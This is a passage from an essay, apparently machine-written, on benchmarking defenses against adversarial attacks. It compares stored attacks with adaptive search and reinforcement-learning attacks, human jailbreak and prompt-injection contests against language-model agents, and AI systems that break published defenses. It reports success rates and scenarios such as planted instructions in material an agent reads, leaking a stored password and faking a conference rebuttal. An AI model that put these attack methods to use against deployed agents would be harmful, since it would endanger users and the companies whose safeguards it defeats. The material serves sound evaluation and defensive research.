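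| Test | Share of weak defenses that pass | Chance that a defense that passes is robust |
|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 10% |
| Stored attacks that developers have seen | 95% | 10.5% |
| Attack by skilled outsiders | 10% | 53% |

The last column gives the chance that a defense that passes is strong, calculated as 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × s), where s is the share of weak defenses that pass. A test that nearly every defense passes barely raises this chance above the initial 10%. The attack by outsiders raises it fivefold, though almost half of the defenses that survive are still weak. It was therefore good evidence of strength when Madry's network withstood Athalye and his coauthors, who had just broken most of the other defenses from the same conference.

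False confidence arises when people treat a test against stored attacks as if it were a test against attackers who adapt. A 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo measures only how often one stored attack succeeds. Adaptive tests can also create false confidence when a defense's own developers run them. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defenses that readers had good reason to trust, because the developers had tried to break them, and found that all thirteen were weaker than reported.

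### What the benchmark side can reply

Nasr and colleagues relied on shared benchmarks, taking the harmful requests for their jailbreak tests from HarmBench and most of their prompt-injection cases from AgentDojo. Without these, readers could not have compared the 2% with the 96%. The experiment discredits AgentDojo's stored attack but depends on AgentDojo's tasks and its automatic check of whether the attacker succeeded.

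The same data also show what an adaptive test can contribute to comparisons. Nasr and colleagues caution against comparing their numbers across defenses, but they also ran one search on the same AgentDojo cases for seven defenses and several models. These are some of the results for GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025:

| Defense on GPT-5 Mini | Success of the stored attack | Success of the search |
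|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 0% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 0% | 81% |

The stored attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so it couldn't show whether any defense helped. The search does show differences between the defenses. With 80 cases per setup, the drop from 75% to 47% for Spotlighting is nearly four standard errors, which is hard to explain by chance. Nasr and colleagues write that defenses of this kind offer no improvement over the undefended model. That is true of the other models they tested, but seems too strong for GPT-5 Mini. They expect that a larger search would break this model too, in which case Spotlighting has only made attacks require more searching. The table also leaves out how the defenses affect ordinary tasks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding PIGuard cut the share of these tasks the model completed from 74% to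 39%.

Defenses are much harder to compare using human attackers. In the contest, 28.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defense and 43.7% succeeded with Spotlighting. It is more likely that different people attempted the two challenges, or put in different amounts of effort, than that Spotlighting made the model easier to attack. The contest also rewarded shorter versions of successful attacks, so people who had already won had a reason to keep submitting. The success rate per submission therefore depends on the contestants and the rules as much as on the defense.

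Another objection is cost. Nasr and colleagues include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their reinforcement-learning attack used a private model without safety training, which most university groups couldn't obtain, and ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case. Few groups could repeat that or pay for a contest. The search attack is more affordable. It used a commercial model and built on open-source software, and its successful attacks took a median of at most 110 queries for every combination of model and defense.

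## Designs that combine a shared test with attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues kept AgentDojo's tasks and success check and replaced only the attack. RobustBench lists the results of tailored attacks next to its standard score. Both approaches depend on somebody volunteering a stronger attack. Other designs include an adapting attacker in the test, and they differ mainly in who attacks and what the organizers hold fixed.

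### Two contests for image classifiers

At NeurIPS in 2017, Google Brain ran a contest in which some teams submitted defenses and others attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) argue that a defense's inventor can't test it properly with attacks she picked herself. A contest between independent teams trying to win is less conclusive than a proof, but much closer to real conditions.

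The organizers ran every attack against every defense on 5,000 secret images. They set a limit, between 4 and 16 steps, on how much attackers could change each colour value. The contest drew 107 defenses, 91 attacks that aimed for any wrong label and 65 that aimed for a particular one. The winning defense, which *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes, cleaned each image before classifying it. Its developers had trained it on images from 14 kinds of attack.

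However, attackers could not query the defenses they had to beat. They produced one altered version of each image and hoped it would fool as many unknown networks as possible. The method from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) won both attack tracks. In the first track, it computed changes that fooled eight known networks at once. So the attacks were new, but nobody had fitted them to a particular defense. Kurakin and colleagues themselves note that defenses of the winning kind fail against an attacker who knows about them.

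Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, saw this as the main flaw of the 2017 contest and changed the rules for 2018. An attack program could now send each model up to 1,000 queries per image, though it saw only the resulting label. There was no fixed limit on the size of a change. Instead, a model scored well if attackers needed large changes to fool it:

model score = median over images of the smallest change with which any of the five best attacks fooled the model

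Taking the smallest change for each image avoids DeepSec's mistake of averaging strong and weak attacks. The organizers planned to choose a new top five every two weeks, using fresh secret images, so that both sides could respond to each other from July to November. Teams had to publish their code to enter the final round. Like RobustBench, the contest excluded models that make random choices.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) reports that its method, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, came first out of about 2,000 submissions. On average, attackers needed changes 11.41% larger to fool it than to fool the runner-up. Later RobustBench record holders built on this method. *Guessing Smart* (2018), whose attack came second in one of the tracks, reports that most winning models used a form of adversarial training and that denoisers were "notably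 absent". So when attackers could query the models, the winner was a method that has lasted rather than one that fails against informed attackers. Two contests are too few to show that allowing queries caused this, especially since the field had learned a lot between them.

All three tracks, one for defenses and two for attacks, closed on November 1, 2018. An attack program could still probe a defense submitted that day, but its developers could no longer study the defense and try something else, and an attack invented after the deadline couldn't change the result. The deadline therefore took away the attacker's advantage of moving last, which is the main reason for adaptive testing.

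### How cryptographers run contests

Brendel and colleagues compare their contest to cryptography, where people trust a design because it has survived attacks made specifically for it. NIST, the American standards agency, chose the encryption standard AES this way. It called for proposals in 1997 and required every cipher to encrypt blocks of 128 bits with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, and every team to publish a full specification. NIST let rival teams and outsiders attack the fifteen candidates however they liked, and in 2000 it chose a Belgian design called Rijndael.

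In 2016 NIST opened a similar contest for encryption and signature methods that would withstand quantum computers. In July 2022 it selected four algorithms and kept four other candidates for a further round, including SIKE, which had unusually short public keys. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered the secret key of SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

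That version was supposed to be about as hard to break as guessing a 128-bit AES key, which could take 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) tries. A processor core completes about 10¹³ cycles in an hour. Even allowing for the difference in work between a try and a cycle, the estimate was too high by more than 20 orders of magnitude.

The estimate was based on an attacker using the best known general method for finding a hidden map between two elliptic curves. But SIKE also made public extra information about its secret map, because the two parties needed that information to agree on a key. Castryck and Decru exploited this information using a theorem from 1997. A benchmark that ran the best general attack on SIKE every year would have kept supporting the wrong estimate.

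SIKE's basic scheme dated from 2011 and had withstood eleven years of public study before it was broken, so survival does not prove security, even when the attackers are experts. But the contest also worked as intended, because SIKE was broken before it became a standard. Because the specification was fixed and public, one attack was enough to show everyone that the scheme was insecure. NIST standardized what people could measure by running the programs, such as speed and key length, and left security to open-ended attack.

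Robustness researchers can't easily copy this. NIST's second contest began with 69 candidates and ran for years, whereas thousands of papers deal with adversarial examples. The incentives also differ, because a cryptographer who breaks a leading cipher candidate becomes well known in the field. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) write in *AutoAdvExBench* that academics usually don't regard breaking a single machine-learning defense as a research contribution, so people who publish attacks break eight or more defenses at once. This helps explain why few people have volunteered to attack defenses.

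### Contests against language-model agents

Prize money can attract attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest with $171,800 in prizes, where almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules. An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for instance to make a purchase or open a medical record. The organizers fixed 44 scenarios, 22 models and the criteria for success, but contestants could write whatever they liked. An automated judge ruled on each entry, and contestants could appeal to experts at British and American government institutes.

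Contestants repeatedly broke every model and together achieved every kind of violation the organizers had specified. Attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when instructions were planted in material the agent read, compared with 5.7% when requests were typed directly to the agent, which suggests that tests limited to chat miss the larger danger.

Comparing models using the contest is harder. OpenAI's o3 joined late, and the organizers say this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it, presumably because contestants had already learned what worked. The average success rate over all models also depends on whether one counts attempts or sessions. About 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is 3.4%, but the published average, which counts sessions, is 12.7%.

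*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest on the same platform that dealt with some of these problems. Each contestant saw the 13 models under random names, so nobody could target a particular company, and most models faced 130 to 160 attackers. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model also judged whether the agent's final answer hid the action from the user, since an attack that the user notices does less damage.

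The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Uneven effort is unlikely to explain this 17-fold difference. Smaller differences are less reliable, because contestants could switch freely between models and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. Contestants also had more information than most real attackers, including the whole conversation so far and the exact action they had to trigger.

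A contest that rewards only successful attacks can make a useless defense look excellent, because a model that refuses everything never obeys an attacker. *Gandalf the Red* addresses this problem with D-SEC, a framework that includes legitimate users as a separate group from attackers, lets attackers try several times, and combines security and usefulness into an objective that developers can optimize. Gandalf is an online game in which players try to trick a language model, and its developers have released 279,000 of the players' attacks.

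The simplest way to combine the two is a weighted average, as in this example with invented numbers:

value = (1 − w) × share of attackers stopped + w × share of ordinary users served well

Suppose defense A stops 99% of attackers and serves 80% of users well, while defense B stops 95% and serves 98%. If a defense's score is a weighted average of these two rates, with weight w on serving users and 1 − w on stopping attackers, A scores higher only when w is below about 0.18. A benchmark that reports only attack success in effect sets w to zero, so A ranks higher.

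The Gandalf data also show that counting wrongly refused requests isn't enough, because some defenses, such as extra instructions in the prompt, made the model's answers less useful even when it refused nothing. The released attacks help researchers study how people adapt, but as a test they are a fixed set of inputs that developers can train on.

### AgentDojo and its default attacks

AgentDojo fixes the environment and lets researchers replace the attack. According to Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, it contains 97 user tasks and 629 test cases with planted instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 69% of the tasks without an attack and 45% under attack. The title of AgentDojo's 2024 paper describes it as "a dynamic environment", and Nasr and colleagues used it that way in their contest. Each entry went into AgentDojo as a custom attack, and the software automatically checked whether it had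 worked.

Even so, many people know AgentDojo through the success rates of the attacks that come with it. A group with a new defense can run one of these attacks and soon have a number that looks comparable with earlier papers. If the group writes a stronger attack instead, its defense will look worse than rivals tested only against the default attacks. The benchmark allows adaptive attacks, but a researcher who wants to top a table has good reason not to use them. The resulting numbers can be very misleading. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2%, but it rose to 96% under a search-based attack.

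Using the same environment doesn't guarantee the same metric either. Contestants had to make the agent complete both the attacker's task and the user's, but Nasr and colleagues counted only the attacker's task in their main results, to match their automated attacks. Two groups could use the same AgentDojo cases and the same attack and still publish different success rates.

Reviewers could ask for an adaptive attack on every defense, but some adaptive attacks are weak. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defense for agents, tested an adaptive attack called AutoDojo on AgentDojo with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. AutoDojo did little better than the original attacks, so the paper leaves it out of the reported stress tests. The paper acknowledges that this result may hold only for that attack and model. The result could mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. A weak attack seems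 more likely, given what a search did to MetaSecAlign.

### An automated attacker that learns during the test

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, also fix the attacker, but it is a language model that adapts during the test. It writes an attack, receives the defender's answer and the score, and tries again, up to 15 times. The defender has no record of earlier rounds, as if the attacker had opened a new session each time. In one of the 21 scenarios, the defender decides which papers a conference accepts, and the attacker writes a rebuttal for a paper that should be rejected. In another, the attacker tries to get an earlier user's password from a coding assistant that has it in its context.

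Three models played both roles in every combination. With five battles for each scenario and pairing, this made 945 battles. The table shows how often each defender had failed by a given round.

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

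(In the abstract for ICML 2026, Jain and colleagues give a slightly higher range after 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

All three models look almost perfectly safe if only the first round is scored. That score may slightly understate how well one-shot attacks work, because it comes from longer battles, and an attacker with 14 tries left may begin by probing. A separate experiment on three scenarios is more convincing. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, while an attacker with the same 15 attempts but no record of them won none. So the attacker succeeded by learning from the answers, and extra tries alone did not help.

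A benchmark like this is easy to repeat, but its results depend on choices the organizers make. The same attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defender could remember the conversation. The three defenders failed in 14% to 21% of battles when Opus attacked, but in only 3% to 7% when GPT-5.4 did. Pooling the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, though it took three times as many battles.

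The averages also don't show that Opus and Gemini are weak in different scenarios. In a larger repeat of the password scenario, Opus failed in 30 of 60 battles and Gemini in 3. In the conference scenario, Opus never failed and Gemini failed in 26 of 60. So which model is safer depends on what it will be used for.

Mechanical checks still required judgment. Jain and colleagues also tried a broader check that counts secrets the model repeats while refusing. This raised the number of failures from 25 to 48 for Opus, but only from 30 to 34 for GPT-5.4, which reversed their ranking. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant under the original check.

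The researchers then replayed 62 successful attack sequences unchanged. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had first worked against, but in only 12% of trials against the other two. Sequences that had worked against GPT-5.4 also worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had worked against Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A benchmark that stores attacks found on one model will probably make that model look weaker, relative to the others, than it is.

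The accompanying contest may be the most useful part for researchers who develop defenses. All entrants had to protect or attack the same open model, gpt-oss-20b, so differences in the results came from their software. Over 18,422 battles, the attack success rate varied by 23.7 percentage points across defenses, excluding two entries that often crashed. The defenses that attackers beat less often did not do noticeably worse on ordinary requests, although those requests came from different scenarios than the attacks.

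### AI systems that attack published defenses

*AutoAdvExBench* instead fixes the defenses and scores the attackers. An AI system receives the code of a published image defense, usually with the paper, and 1,000 images. It may use any method to alter the images, as long as the changes stay within the size limit. Success is simple to verify by running the defense on the altered images and counting the errors.

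Carlini and colleagues narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 sufficiently different defenses with public code, but after a few hours' work on each, they could get only 46 to run. The others failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. Independent attackers can't test defenses that experts can't run, and RobustBench's collection of working models is valuable for this reason alone.

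The benchmark contains 51 implementations of those defenses and 24 simplified ones from a course. An attack counts as successful if it cuts the defense's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unmodified images.

| Attacker | Simplified defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of systems | 87% | 37% |

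The last two rows come from the final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). They describe systems from mid-2025, and today's would probably do considerably better. The gap between the columns is the more lasting result. Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses. A benchmark made of tidy examples would have missed most of that difference.

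An automated attacker could ease the shortage of volunteers. The early systems cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, so a journal could afford to run one on every submission. But surviving such an attack is weak evidence that a defense is robust. In the March 2025 tests, no system broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the systems kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

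Published attacks on some of the defenses may also be in the systems' training data. Carlini and colleagues did not consider this a serious problem at the time, since even giving a system the relevant attack paper hardly helped. It could become serious as the systems improve, but new defenses appear often enough to replace the old ones. Outsiders can check each attempt in the logs, which *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* provides by defense and model.

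### Renewed and hidden tests

Human contests are too expensive to repeat for every new model, so organizers often save the best attacks and replay them. The 2025 agent contest produced a set of 4,700 attacks, and its organizers planned a private leaderboard, updated through further contests. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 attacks from their own contest. They published the test environment but only 95 of the attack texts, which had worked on an open Qwen model and on no closed model. Other researchers can ask them to run the full set. MLCommons also keeps its jailbreaks secret.

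But secrecy doesn't stop every developer from training on the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues gave the participating companies the attacks on their own models and on open models to help them improve their defenses. This is sensible for security, but it means that only these companies have seen part of the test. If their next models do better on the same set, nobody can tell how much of the gain would carry over to new attacks.

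Renewing the test solves this problem, and Dziemian and colleagues intend to hold new contests every quarter with new scenarios and models. But then scores from different quarters aren't comparable. Contestants succeeded in 3.4% of attempts in the 2025 contest and 3.2% in the later one. We can't tell from these rates how much agents improved, because the later contest used different tasks and usually required the attack to stay hidden from the user. Running a few old models in every round would help with comparison, as it would for MLCommons.

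Software can also renew a test. A 2025 method called Jailbreak Distillation runs existing attacks on a few development models, collects the resulting prompts and selects an effective subset. The organizers test all models on these prompts until they run the program again. Rerunning it is much cheaper than holding a contest, and it makes memorized prompts useless. However, the new prompts still come from old attack methods, so a defense that happens to defeat those methods would pass every new edition, just as SIKE would have passed an annual test with the best general attack.

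### Success as a function of the attacker's budget

Most tests report one success rate at one budget, and the choice of budget can decide which model looks better. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Opus 4.6 had failed slightly more often than GPT-5.4 after ten rounds, but less often after 15. The difference is small enough to be chance. It still shows why a curve is more informative:

s(k) = share of test cases in which the attacker has succeeded within k attempts

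A curve also makes it easier to compare results from groups with different resources. If one group stops after 100 attempts and another after 1,000, readers can compare their results at 100. The groups don't have to agree on a cap, and a well-funded group can extend the curve without making earlier results useless.

The 2025 agent contest's organizers report such a curve for their stored attacks. Models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios with one query, and most did so in close to 100% with ten. A developer who tested each scenario once could think her model was fairly safe, although an attacker with a short list of known prompts would almost certainly succeed. The curve is not an upper limit on what ten queries can achieve, because these attackers only worked through a list, and someone who learned from the answers might have succeeded sooner.

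A plot of successful attacks against attempts can show whether attackers are running out of ideas. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts, with no sign that contestants had exhausted the weaknesses of even the most robust model. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who tried 500 times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. However, the count includes repeated successes in the same scenario, so it can keep rising even if no attack ever succeeds in some scenarios. Plotting the share of scenarios broken would give better evidence.

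An attacker's effort includes more than the number of attempts. A query written by an expert takes longer than one written by a program, and an attack on an image classifier may need a lot of computation but no queries to anyone else's system. *AutoAdvExBench* sets no limit on attempts, time or money, but Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report all of them. Results also depend on when testing stops. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, attack success was still rising at round 15, where the researchers stopped to save computation, so the final figures are weak evidence of how an attacker would do by round 100.

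### The designs compared

The ratings below are judgments based on the results above.

| Design | Comparability | Resistance to overfitting | Cost | Reproducibility by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 image contest | High among entries, low with later models | High while the contest ran | Months of work by many teams | Fairly good, since finalists had to publish their code |
| NIST's cryptography contests | High for speed and key length, a matter of expert judgment for security | Very high | Years of expert work | Very good, with public specifications and attacks |
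| Human contests against agents | Moderate, because effort varies between models | High | Prizes of $40,000 to $171,800, plus organization | Poor, because nobody can rerun the contestants |
| AgentDojo with its default attacks | High | Low | Low | Very good |
| AgentDojo with a new attack for each defense | Moderate, with shared tasks but unequal attacks | High | Modest for a search, high for a human contest | Good if researchers publish the attack code |
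| *Adaptive Adversaries* | High with the same attacker, budget and scoring | Moderate, since developers can train against a known attacker | About 26,000 model calls for the main experiment | Good until companies change their models |
| *AutoAdvExBench* | High for attackers, weak for defenses | Moderate, because published attacks may enter training data | $0.51 to $3.74 per defense in early 2025 | Good, with public code and logs |
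| Hidden or renewed attack sets | High within an edition, low between editions | High, except for companies that receive the attacks | A new contest, or a new run of the software, for each edition | Poor while the attacks stay secret |
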